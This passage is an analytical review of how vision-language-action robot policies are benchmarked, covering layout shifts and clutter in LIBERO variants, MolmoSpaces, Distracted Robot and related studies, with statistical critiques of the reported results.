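In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested robots on targets among, under or inside other objects in simulated homes. They filtered their scenes with a planner, a program that computes the robot's movements from full information about the scene, including the exact position of targets the cameras can't see. The planner picks a suitable grasp for the object from a stored list, works out the gripper positions needed before and during the grasp, and calculates joint angles that reach them. For an object in a drawer, it first does the same for the drawer's handle. Only scenes where the planner succeeds can enter the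 benchmark.

This check is more demanding than MCU's, in which a language model reviews the scene and the game confirms that the commands run. It shows that at least one sequence of movements works, but not that the sequence is a good one, because the planner ignores collisions and may knock other objects over on its way to the target. A scene can pass even if there is no way to reach the cup without breaking the glasses around it. A benchmark that penalises collisions would need a planner that avoids them.

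Another problem is that the planner has full information, while a robot that sees only camera images might have no way to tell which of two upturned mugs hides a ball. Guru and colleagues therefore start the attempt with the mugs hanging in mid-air and check that the ball is visible in the first image. The robot then has the information it needs, as long as it remembers that image.

The planner scores 100% on every task in the final scenes because the filter removed every scene where it failed, so the score is not evidence that the cluttered scenes are easy. Measuring how much harder clutter makes the task in general requires a competent agent that played no part in choosing the scenes and has to rely on the same cameras. TiPToP, a system from Guru and colleagues, comes close to this. It combines a vision-language model with conventional planning, but it also receives depth images. It did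 nearly twice as well as the best learned policy at picking objects out of clutter, yet it still got markedly worse as clutter increased. So part of the decline there, as in RoboPRO, probably reflects the difficulty of clutter itself.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose an arm lifts the cup in 8 of 10 attempts on a tidy table and 5 of 10 on a cluttered one. This looks like a substantial drop, but ten attempts are too few to be sure of it. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range in which the true success rate plausibly lies. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, its limits are

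$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Eight successes in ten give an interval of 0.49 to 0.94, and five in ten give 0.24 to 0.76. The intervals overlap over more than half their length. An exact test on these results gives a p-value of about 0.35, so luck alone would often produce a difference this large.

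With 200 attempts, as in Colosseum V2, the same rates give intervals of 0.74 to 0.85 and 0.43 to 0.57, which do not overlap, so the fall is clear.

MCU's hard-mode scores come from roughly ten attempts per task, so they are closer to the first example. The Wilson interval doesn't strictly apply because the scores are graded, and graded scores usually vary less than pass/fail results with the same average. The example still shows roughly how large a change has to be to stand out from chance, and GROOT's drop of 0.35 on the bed task is hard to dismiss.

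Using the same scenes for every policy makes comparisons more precise, because scenes differ so much in difficulty. With separate random samples, one policy could come out ahead just by getting more of the easy scenes. Guru and colleagues ran three learned policies in the same 1,000 cluttered scenes. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have succeeded in about 5.5 scenes, but they did so in 38.

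### Can a model do the scoring?

Thousands of attempts are too many for people to watch, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to score them. Zheng and colleagues checked MCU's automatic scorer against expert players, who gave 227 ratings on about 50 tasks. For task progress, the scorer's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was almost as high as the correlation of 0.83 between two people rating the same attempt. The scorer's correlation with the experts was lower for error recognition (0.68) and creativity (0.63).

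Zheng and colleagues also report 91.5% agreement with people, but on an easier test. The scorer had to pick the better of two attempts, and the test included only pairs where a person had clearly preferred one. Even then, the scorer's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) on task progress ranged from 62 for crafting to 100 for survival and exploration.

Correlation with human ratings also can't reveal a constant bias. If a scorer marks every attempt 0.2 too high, neither the correlation nor the gap between simple and hard scenes changes. A bias that varies with the scene, however, can distort a robustness test. A scorer that mistook a chest for a bed, for instance, would give GROOT too much credit in the house but not on the empty plain.

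The results in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense are much less encouraging. Guru and colleagues labelled 611 videos of robots trying to pick an object out of clutter. Each video received one of five labels: success, no attempt to grasp, contact with the wrong object, a collision with clutter, or a failed grasp of the right object. They then gave several vision-language models eight frames from each video and a picture of the target outlined in red. The best version of each model family averaged between 28% and 52% accuracy at identifying the outcome. Always answering "no attempt to grasp", the most common outcome, would have scored 29%.

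Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can also report very different success rates. Gemini 3.1 was right 51.2% of the time and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 51.6%. Human labels put the robots' success rate at 15%. Gemini 3.1 put it at 32%, largely because it mistook many failed grasps for successful ones. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 put it at only 3% and labeled most of the real successes as failed grasps. At least in this test, neither model reliably detected collisions with clutter. Of the 26 that occurred, Gemini 3.1 identified one and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified three.

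The two benchmarks measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Judging how much of a house an agent has built also differs from detecting a brief touch between a gripper and a jar, which may fall between two frames. A simulator already tracks whether the robot has touched or lifted an object, and Guru and colleagues used that information for the success rates themselves. There is little reason to use a video judge where a program can check the goal. MCU needs one for tasks like "decorate the cave", which have no simple test of success.

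### Do failures in simulation predict failures on real robots?

Most of these tests take place in simulation, where it's easy to run thousands of attempts and restore a scene exactly. Their value depends partly on whether the same changes cause failures in a real room.

Guru and colleagues compared five policies on picking objects out of clutter, using 1,000 simulated attempts for each and 295 real attempts in total. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.79. This is suggestive, but with only five policies a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The five policies ranked in the same order in both settings, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. But the top three were within four points of each other in simulation, so their exact order could easily have been different. The real attempts came from the team's own tests of one policy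 and from cluttered episodes in RoboArena, an existing programme of real-robot tests, and their scenes weren't copies of the simulated ones.

RoboDojo makes the real-world tests in such comparisons more consistent. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and researchers can run their policies remotely on standard hardware. Chen and colleagues fix the lighting, the workspace layout and the procedure for resetting the scene. Resetting matters a great deal in layout tests, because putting a bottle back three centimetres off gives the next policy a slightly different test. But all the simulated tasks use one model of two-armed robot, while the real tasks use three types of robot. If a policy does worse on the real tasks, the cause may be the robot or the task rather than the move out of simulation.

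Morgan and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison by recreating five of their simulated tasks with a real arm. They trained an ACT policy for the arm and ran 20 attempts at each task under each of seven conditions. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Success rates were also too high in simulation. On the best-fit line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would succeed about 15% of the time in simulation.

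Simulation was better at predicting how much of its original success the policy would keep after a change. The simulated and real figures differed by 12.3 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to detect a change that halves success but not one that reduces it by a tenth. The conditions were the plain scene, a missing instruction, and changes to the object's size and to the colours of the object, table, background and light. The comparison did not include moved objects or added distractors, so it does not show how well simulation predicts the effects of layout and clutter.

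## Do robot policies still find an object that has been moved?

Many robot policies still find an object that has moved only a little, but their success rate can fall to almost zero when it has moved far or swapped places with another object. In the clearest failures, the arm reaches for the spot where the object stood during training. Policies from 2026 score better on altered layouts than those from 2025, though their published scores give little evidence of how they handle large moves. All the main tests use simulated arms.

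### Nearly fixed positions in LIBERO

Developers of VLAs usually report results on LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023. It has 40 tasks for one simulated arm, such as putting the alphabet soup in a basket, divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In a standard test, a policy attempts each task 50 times. Scores are now close to the maximum. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), for example, reports 99.0% for the model it introduces.

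*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, and the objects' starting positions differ so little that a person might not notice. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that LIBERO places objects within regions only 2 to 5 cm wide.

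If the soup always stands somewhere in a square 4 cm wide, an arm that reaches for the middle of the square is never more than 2 cm off in either direction. A gripper that opens wide enough will still close around the soup. The policy has to recognise which task it faces, but it can then repeat one movement without working out where the soup is. Only moving the soup farther, say 20 cm, would distinguish this policy from one that locates the soup.

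### Reaching for the old position

Zhou and colleagues observed this error in several forms. When they moved an object away from its usual place, the gripper headed for the original spot. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still made the grasping motion. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the salad dressing. These are illustrated examples without counts, so they don't show how often the error happens.

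Zhou and colleagues also measured how success changed with the distance the object was moved for three VLAs: OpenVLA (2024), π0, and π0's successor, π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 had no success once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. The paper doesn't convert these units to centimetres. If they are metres, as is common in robot simulators, the two weaker models sometimes succeeded when the object was moved up to 20 cm, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that even small offsets send the arm to the old position.

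### How much success do policies lose?

In LIBERO-Plus, a broader study, Fei and colleagues ran ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change: layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Five of the models are OpenVLA or descendants of it, which limits the variety of the sample. Some of the layout results are below.

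| Model | Original scenes | Altered layout | Fall in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 70.3% | 15.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 20.0 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 23.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% | 39.7 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 44.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 60.9 |

The other four models lost between 21 and 24 points. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT were less than two points apart in the original scenes and more than 40 apart in the altered ones, so a high LIBERO score poorly predicts how well a policy will perform in a new layout.

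These falls are smaller than the paper's headline figure, and no model fell below 30% when the layout changed. In the abstract of the version presented at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, Fei and colleagues report performance dropping "from 95% to below 30%" but don't say which changes caused it. In the abstract of their preprint, they link the drop to changes in the camera position and the robot's starting pose. π0, for instance, fell to 15.8% with a new camera position and 6.6% with a new starting pose.

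Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into added objects and moved targets. For five models (π0, π0-Fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA), adding objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it much more. They conclude that the models had learned where targets usually stand instead of what they are.

That reading is plausible, but UniVLA's results don't fit it well. UniVLA scored 34.3% on layout changes overall. If it still succeeded about 90% of the time with added objects, moved targets must have made up more than 60% of the layout scenes, even if it failed on all of them. Either the scenes were split that unevenly, or added objects had more than a marginal effect.

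Fei and colleagues varied the target's height and orientation as well as its place on the table, so a bottle might be tilted. A tilted bottle can require a different grasp, so an arm might find it and still drop it. The fall in success therefore combines failures to locate the target with failures to pick it up.

### What do the image and the instruction contribute?

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to test whether policies repeat one stored movement regardless of what they see, which would require no camera input. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out. When only the external camera was blacked out and the robot's wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts.

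The models therefore use their camera images, although an all-black image is so unlike anything in training that it might disrupt even a policy that needed little visual guidance. The wrist camera may explain why a small move has a limited effect. If the arm heads for the usual spot and the soup is a few centimetres to the side, the close-up view can guide the last part of the reach. It helps much less if the soup is across the table and never comes into view.

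The instruction mattered less. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. They also deleted the instructions to test whether the model was using them at all. Success barely changed on the Object suite and dropped sharply only on the Long suite, where tasks have more steps.

They then kept the scene the same but named a different target. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the attempts they examined, the arm carried out the original task. For example, when told to put the butter in the basket, it put the alphabet soup there. Picking up butter was one of the training tasks, but this scene had always been paired with the request for soup. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before.

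These results suggest a fixed link between image and action. If every recording of one arrangement of groceries shows someone picking up the soup, the arrangement alone predicts the movement, and the policy can fit the training data without using the instruction. But ignoring the instruction is a separate fault from reaching for an old position, because a policy that ignores the instruction could still find the soup after it has been moved.

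### Why are the falls in LIBERO-PRO larger?

Zhou and colleagues say the models they tested score above 90% on standard LIBERO, although Fei and colleagues measured only 76.5% for OpenVLA. When Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions, success rates fell almost to zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. However, π0 succeeded in 70.4% of the altered layouts in LIBERO-Plus.

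Larger moves are a likely reason, but the distances can't be compared directly because Fei and colleagues don't report theirs, and Zhou and colleagues don't specify their units.

Other differences in design point the same way. Some LIBERO-Plus layout scenes only add objects and leave the target where it was. When Fei and colleagues did move the target, they preserved its relation to its neighbours if the task depended on it, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box stayed next to it. Zhou and colleagues changed relative positions too. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which uses LIBERO-PRO to test a robot planner, labels the position test a "position swap". If two objects trade places, the target is probably far outside its usual region, and an arm that goes to the old position reaches the wrong object. LIBERO-X also included swaps at the level where success dropped most.

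LIBERO-PRO is therefore better at detecting memorised positions, while LIBERO-Plus is probably closer to a table that someone has used since the robot last saw it. A score of zero after a swap doesn't mean a policy will fail whenever an object is slightly out of place.

### Is it the search or the grasp that fails?

An arm can fail to pick up a moved cup because it goes to the wrong place or because it goes to the right place but fails to grasp the cup. Emukpere and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two failures. A simulated arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen, and had to grasp whichever one the instruction named. The movement was much the same for every object, so the instruction only determined where the arm should go.

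They weakened the link between object and position in four steps. At the first, each object stayed within its own 4 × 6 cm area, much as in LIBERO. The areas grew to 8 × 12 cm and 12 × 16 cm, and at the last step any object could be anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm table. For each step they trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on demonstrations with the same amount of variation as the test. Because the test scenes were within the range of the training scenes, a low score here, unlike one on LIBERO-PRO, means that the policy failed to learn the skill over that range.

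The results below are percentages of 100 attempts.

| Where an object could be | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own 4 × 6 cm area | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Its own 8 × 12 cm area | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Its own 12 × 16 cm area | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |

The last column is not very informative for the smallest areas, because every point in a 4 × 6 cm rectangle is within 5 cm of the middle. An arm that always went to the middle would score 100%. In the 12 × 16 cm areas, only about 41% of the rectangle is within 5 cm of the middle, so the same strategy would score about 41% if the positions were evenly spread. SmolVLA came within 5 cm every time, so it must have been using the images to find the object within its area. The failures at this step were mostly failed grasps.

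On the open table, a circle of radius 5 cm covers about 4.5% of the surface, so an arm that went to a random point would end near the target about as often as SmolVLA did. Emukpere and colleagues describe smooth, confident grasping movements towards seemingly arbitrary places. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left success at 1%.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies could still grasp but could no longer connect the instruction to the right object. Their results only partly support this. The share of attempts in which the arm grasped anything fell from 98% to 12%, which isn't what one would expect if the skill were intact. However, an attempt in which the arm reaches for empty table doesn't test whether it can grasp.

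In a further test, the table held a single object, so SmolVLA did not have to choose a target. It ended within 5 cm of the object in 38% of attempts and grasped it in 15%. Both rates were much higher than with five objects, so choosing the target was part of the difficulty. But the arm still usually missed the object, and often failed to grasp it even when close.

A policy that could find objects but chose between two at random should have ended near the right one in 19% of attempts, about half the rate with one object. SmolVLA did so in 4%, and it grasped either object in only 4%. The second object seems to have disrupted the policy's search as well as sending the arm to the wrong object.

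The larger π0.5 did slightly better on the open table, ending near the named object in 16% of attempts and grasping it in 6%. However, Emukpere and colleagues froze its vision component and trained only the part that produces actions, so these figures may underestimate what π0.5 could learn.

Another of their experiments gives the clearest evidence that the policy memorised positions. They again used five small areas, but let each object appear in only three of them during training. At test time the objects stood in the other two, so the policy had seen every object and every area, but not those pairings. Success fell from 44% on familiar pairings to 0% on new ones, and the share of attempts that ended near the named object fell from 100% to 2%. Choosing an area at random would have given about 20%, so the 2% suggests that the arm was going to the areas where it had learned to expect the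 object. It still grasped something in 31% of attempts.

The policy still used the images to choose where to reach, rather than memorising a single movement per object. On familiar pairings, the target could be in any of three areas, and the arm always went to the right one. But the images didn't guide the arm to an area where the object had never been.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a less bleak result for π0.5. Its benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, tests familiar conditions, new combinations and new domains separately. π0.5 was the best model, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations. Its results suggest that SmolVLA's 0% doesn't reflect a limit of VLAs in general. The paper attributes most failures to unstable perception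 and to trouble linking what the model perceives to the right action, which fits the other evidence that no single fault explains all the failures.

### Layout scores in autumn 2026

Newer models have raised the scores on LIBERO-Plus. The right baseline for their layout scores is OpenVLA-OFT's 74.2% on the final benchmark, which is lower than its earlier 77.1% because Fei and colleagues had removed the easiest scenes. The highest layout score among recent papers is 89.9%, from *PLaW-VLA* (2026). *JevVLA* (2026) reports 84.1%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 79.1% for the model ABot-M0. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compare several models trained only on standard LIBERO.

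| Model | Source of the score | Layout | All seven changes | Altered scenes in training? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| PLaW-VLA | *PLaW-VLA* | 89.9% | 72.7% | No |
| JevVLA | *JevVLA* | 84.1% | 80.2% | Unclear |
| MemoryVLA++ | Yin and colleagues | 83.8% | 73.1% | No |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 79.1% | 80.0% | No |
| SimpleMemVLA | Yin and colleagues | 78.0% | 78.4% | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | *AgenticRoboRL* | 77.6% | 79.6% | Yes |
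| MergeVLA | Shi and colleagues | 75.1% | 72.0% | No |
| FlowMem | Shi and colleagues | 71.2% | 77.3% | No |

A model's overall score is a poor predictor of its layout score. PLaW-VLA has the best layout score in the table but one of the lowest overall scores, and FlowMem scores higher overall but fails nearly three times as often on layout. Training on altered scenes doesn't guarantee a high layout score. OpenVLA-OFT+ was trained on scenes with added objects but no moved targets, and several models trained without altered scenes scored higher on layout.

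Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Yin and colleagues report a layout score of 84.7% for MemoryVLA, the predecessor of MemoryVLA++, while Shi and colleagues report 75.1%. Both say it was trained only on standard LIBERO, so the gap of almost ten points must come from some other difference in training or testing.

*ΔWAM* (2026) claims the highest total, 87.8%, but a layout score of only 58.4%. The total is too high to be consistent with the five category scores it discusses. Weighted by the official number of scenes for each kind of change, those scores would allow at most 84.0%, even if the model scored 100% on the other two categories. It is also unclear whether the "official demonstrations" used for training included altered scenes.

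PLaW-VLA's score, if it holds up, is good evidence of progress on moved targets. Fei and colleagues balanced the final benchmark across the subtypes of each change. If that means half of the layout scenes have moved targets, a model that scores 89.9% on layout overall must have succeeded on at least about 80% of those scenes, even if all its failures involved moved targets. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 48% for OpenVLA-OFT. But a policy that handles the moves in LIBERO-Plus could still reach for the wrong object after a swap like those in LIBERO-PRO.

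## Do robot policies pick the right object when others surround it?

Robot policies often fail to pick the right object when others surround it. In the hardest of the recent tests, five policies lifted the requested object in only 3% to 18% of cluttered scenes, and they went for the wrong object more often when other objects were close to the target. In LIBERO-Plus, however, extra objects barely lowered the success of several models. The difference probably depends on whether a policy has to look for its target or has already learned roughly where it will be.

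Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug. It may reach for a second mug nearby instead. A cereal box in front may hide the handle from the camera, making it harder for the policy to recognise the mug and to tell where to grasp it. A jar right beside the mug may leave too little room for the gripper's fingers, or change the image enough that the policy misjudges the mug's position by a centimetre. These failures can look alike. If the gripper closes on the jar, the policy may have mistaken the jar for the mug, or aimed at the mug and missed.

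### Clutter packed around the target

Guru and colleagues built 1,000 scenes in simulated homes for a task they call "pick with occlusion". In each scene, a program chooses a target and moves other graspable objects to within a set distance of it. The program picks a direction and distance for each object, checks that the object touches nothing there, and lets the physics simulator settle the scene. The objects mostly end up around the target. A separate task uses a steeper angle, which piles them on top of it. The positions of the camera and the robot's base also vary between scenes, and the robot has about 20 seconds to lift the target.

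The test is zero-shot, so none of the five policies had trained on these scenes. But their developers had fine-tuned all of them on DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations recorded with the same type of arm that the test uses.

π0 succeeded in 2.8% of scenes, π0-FAST in 8.2% and π0.5 in 14.1%. MolmoAct2, a VLA that estimates depth as an intermediate step, reached 17.2%. DreamZero, which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do, reached 18.0%. The margins of error are about 2.5 points for the best three, so their order is uncertain.

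Clutter only partly explains these low scores. In another of Guru and colleagues' tasks, which had no added clutter, the best three policies lifted the requested object in roughly 40% to 50% of attempts. That task used different homes and objects, so it is only a rough guide to their performance in tidier scenes. A more useful comparison is within the cluttered set, where every policy's success rate was more than 50% lower in scenes with at least five distractors close to the target than in scenes with none.

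To find out what went wrong, Guru and colleagues labelled videos of three policies in the same 201 scenes. They compared scenes with at most one nearby object to scenes with more. In the more crowded scenes, approaching or grasping the wrong object became one of the main failures and accounted for almost all of the drop in success. They conclude that perception is one of the policies' weaknesses.

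Across all 611 labelled videos, the robot went for the wrong object in 26% of attempts, failed to grasp the right one in another 26%, and never touched an object it could pick up in 29%. Failed grasps and failures to touch any such object lower success even with few objects around, while wrong choices account for most of the extra failures in clutter.

The "wrong object" label is also broad, covering any attempt in which the gripper touched an object other than the target, even without grasping it. If the robot seemed to be aiming for the target and hit something on the way, the label was supposed to be "clutter collision", but the person watching had to judge the robot's aim. Some of the wrong-object failures may therefore have been clumsy movements towards the right object. Even when the robot clearly went for the wrong object, the label doesn't show whether the policy misunderstood the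 instruction, failed to recognise the target or couldn't see enough of it.

### A single score for clutter

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) gives each scene one score for clutter, based on a measure from research on human vision called feature congestion. A program measures how much colour, contrast and edge orientation vary within each part of an image, at several scales. Another object stands out less where these features already vary a lot. For example, a red mug is easier to spot on a white table than on a patterned cloth covered in coloured packets. Simply counting the objects near a target would give a small grey bolt the same weight as a bright cereal box.

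Rasouli and colleagues calculate this from the robot's camera view and from directly overhead, then combine the two. The overhead view includes objects missing from the camera view and gives some idea of how crowded the workspace is.

They write that the score also captures how similar the distractors are to the target. It can do so only indirectly, because the calculation doesn't depend on which object is the target. A picture of a spoon beside a screwdriver gets the same score whichever of the two the robot has to pick up. The score also rises with background texture, so two scenes can have equal scores for different reasons.

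For the simulated tests, Rasouli and colleagues used six tasks from SIMPLER, a simulator designed to reproduce particular real robot set-ups. They scattered 1 to 12 household objects over the workspace, with gaps between them and some room around the target. They left out objects that would make the instruction ambiguous and scenes where more than half of the target was out of sight. The final set of 6,000 scenes covered the range of clutter scores evenly.

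Three VLAs attempted all six tasks. Scores are the share of scenes in which each policy completed the task.

| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Fall in points | Cluttered scenes, no contact with distractors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 26.3 | 10.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 | 9.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 34.7 | 8.4% |

Rasouli and colleagues describe the largest drop as 34%, but this is in percentage points; SpatialVLA lost 59% of its original success rate. The last column counts only successes in which the robot touched no distractor. This excludes about four in five of the successes of CogACT and π0, though many of the contacts may have been harmless.

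Success mostly fell as the clutter score rose, but the rate of decline varied by policy. SpatialVLA reached its lowest success by the middle of the score range. CogACT and π0 declined at first, stayed fairly level through the middle and declined again in the most cluttered scenes. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to average success, but it can't be used to explain a particular failure.

In some failures, the arm clearly confused one object with another. One arm picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a tin of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. In other failures, the arm passed over the target without reaching for it, or repeatedly grasped and released a can of Pepsi. When π0 failed to reach the target, its gripper sometimes never came within half a metre of it, which looks more like a search in the wrong place than a near miss.

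But choosing the wrong object can't explain all the failures. π0 failed to grasp the target in 28.7% of scenes and failed the whole task in 53%, so nearly half of its failures came after it had grasped the right object. Five of the six tasks require the robot to put the object somewhere after grasping it, which gives it more chances to fail. CogACT had almost the same success rate as π0, but only about a quarter of its failures came after a correct grasp, so the two policies may need different improvements.

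Rasouli and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm. They fine-tuned it on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, with only the necessary objects on the table. In 216 test scenes with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors, it succeeded 47% of the time, and success again tended to fall as the clutter score rose. A single distractor sometimes made it choose the wrong object. Each of the eight clutter levels had an average of 27 attempts, so small differences between levels don't mean much.

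### More objects, or a partly hidden target?

In simulated tests by Rasouli and colleagues, success fell as the number of distractors rose to about five, then stayed roughly the same up to twelve. Guru and colleagues found that success fell almost steadily as the number rose, probably because they counted only objects close to the target. When objects are scattered over a whole table, the eighth or ninth may be too far from the target to affect success.

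As more of the target was hidden, success dropped steeply until about 20% was out of sight. It then levelled off for CogACT and π0 but eventually fell to zero for SpatialVLA. A person can usually recognise a mug with a fifth of it hidden, so such a large early drop is surprising.

Occlusion may affect the policy in ways other than hiding part of the target. An object that hides the target is often close to it and may also be in the gripper's way. Scenes with many objects are also more likely to have one in front of the target. Rasouli and colleagues sorted finished scenes by number of objects and by occlusion but did not vary one while keeping the other fixed. Blanking out part of the target in the camera image, with nothing physically in front of it, would show how much the loss of visual information matters.

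The published success rates for scenes with and without occlusion don't show whether occlusion does harm either. For π0 they are 12.4% with occlusion and 34.6% without, which add up to its overall success rate of 47.0%. The figures for CogACT and, apart from rounding, SpatialVLA also add up to their overall rates. Each figure is therefore probably the number of successes in that group as a share of all scenes, not of the scenes in the group. If few scenes had a partly hidden target, the figure for occlusion would be low even if occlusion did no harm.

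### Do policies fail in the same scenes?

Rasouli and colleagues emphasise that the policies often succeed in different scenes. They write that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0. If both policies succeed nearly half the time, that overlap is low, about what chance would predict.

Their other results imply more agreement. At least one of the three policies succeeded in about 67% of the scenes. CogACT succeeded in 48% and π0 in 47%, so both must have succeeded in at least 28% (48 + 47 − 67), compared with about 23% if their successes were unrelated. That overlap is at least 58% of CogACT's successes, so the 45% is more likely to be a share of the scenes that at least one of the three policies solved.

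The policies therefore agreed more often than chance predicts, which fits the overlap that Guru and colleagues found between three policies in their own scenes. Some scenes are harder for every policy, but each policy also has its own weaknesses. The best single policy solved 48% of the scenes, and at least one of the three solved 67%, so many failures happened in scenes that another policy solved.

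### The orange and the orange juice

The type of object nearby can matter much more than the number of objects. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used six simulated tasks in which a robot moves one object onto another. They ran each task with and without distractors, using 24 arrangements and three repeats of each. The distractors did only moderate harm in every task except one, in which the robot had to put a carton of orange juice on a plate and the distractor was an orange.

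The table compares two versions of π0 with SpatialVLA and Magma, a VLA trained on both robot data and ordinary image-and-text tasks. One version of π0 had the model's usual pretraining on data from many robots and was then fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a set of real demonstrations with household objects. The other started from the same vision-language model but learned robot control from BridgeV2 alone. The first two columns are averages over the other five tasks.

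| Policy | Five tasks, no distractors | Five tasks, distractors | Juice, no orange | Juice, with orange | Moved a wrong object, with orange |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0, fine-tuned | 44% | 30% | 31% | 0% | 78% |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 55% | 48% | 31% | 4% | 74% |
| Magma | 23% | 20% | 29% | 8% | 50% |
| SpatialVLA | 18% | 23% | 13% | 0% | 50% |

The policies moved a wrong object in at least half of their attempts when the orange was present, but in at most about 4% of attempts on any task with the other distractors. SpatialVLA's gripper came within 5 cm of the carton in every attempt without the orange and in none with it.

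An orange and a juice carton have different shapes, so the shared word is a more likely cause than a similar appearance. Another test by Fang and colleagues supports this. In a task with a carrot, the policies rarely moved the wrong object when distractors were added, or when the instruction described the carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable instead of naming it. But when the instruction mentioned a rabbit and a toy rabbit was on the table, wrong choices rose sharply, especially for the fine-tuned π0. The policies seem to have linked a word in the instruction to the wrong object in the picture.

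Fang and colleagues also asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, about some of the same scenes. In the rabbit example, it worked out that the instruction meant the carrot. They argue that training on robot actions weakened this ability in π0. The example fits their argument, but answering a question about a picture is easier than guiding an arm, and a few examples can't show how often the ability is lost.

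In the tasks with other distractors, the robots usually got close to the right object and failed later. With distractors beside the carrot, for example, the fine-tuned π0 came within 5 cm of the carrot every time and grasped it in 71% of attempts, but got it onto the plate in only 22%. Fang and colleagues call this an "intention-action gap", because the robot appears to aim for the right object but can't complete the task. When objects stand close together, coming within 5 cm of the target is weak evidence of aim, and much weaker than grasping it, because a gripper reaching for a neighbouring object could pass just as near.

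SpatialVLA did slightly better with the other distractors than without them, possibly because a table with a few extra objects looks more like the household scenes in its training data than a nearly empty one does. The improvement is small enough that it could also be chance.

### Finding the object but missing the grasp

Robots often miss a grasp even when nothing else is near the target. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reviewed 180 failures by four policies on a two-armed robot and in simulation. The tasks on the physical robot were cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts, all on a plain white table.

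Errors just before or during the grasp made up 32% of the failures, more than any other kind. Sometimes the gripper closed a few millimetres to one side of the object or just above it. Other times it arrived with the wrist turned the wrong way and pushed the object instead of pinching it. On the bag, a gripper grabbed the fabric instead of the small zip tab. Letting go too early, too late or in the wrong place caused another 18%, and gradual drift from the intended movement caused 15%. Only 10% came from doing something other than the instructed task.

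When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects to new places, OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, RDT-1B, had success rates of 15% or lower. They still brought the gripper to roughly the right location about 80% of the time, but then often missed by less than a centimetre. The success rates alone could wrongly suggest that these policies couldn't find the objects.

These results show that small errors are common before any clutter is added, and clutter could make the same errors more serious. A gripper that is half a centimetre off may still catch a sponge on an empty table, but with a jar beside the sponge, the same error could put a finger on top of the jar. Zhang and colleagues did not vary clutter on its own, so the results don't show that neighbouring objects cause bad grasps.

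Simulations by Rasouli and colleagues give some evidence that lack of room isn't the only problem. They left enough space around each target for the robot to grasp it, yet failures to grasp the target still rose with the clutter score, by 10% across the range of scores for π0 and by more than 20% for the other policies. These failures include attempts where the arm went to the wrong object, so we can't tell from them how often clutter made the robot fail to grasp the right object after reaching for it.

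### Why did added objects do so little harm in LIBERO-Plus?

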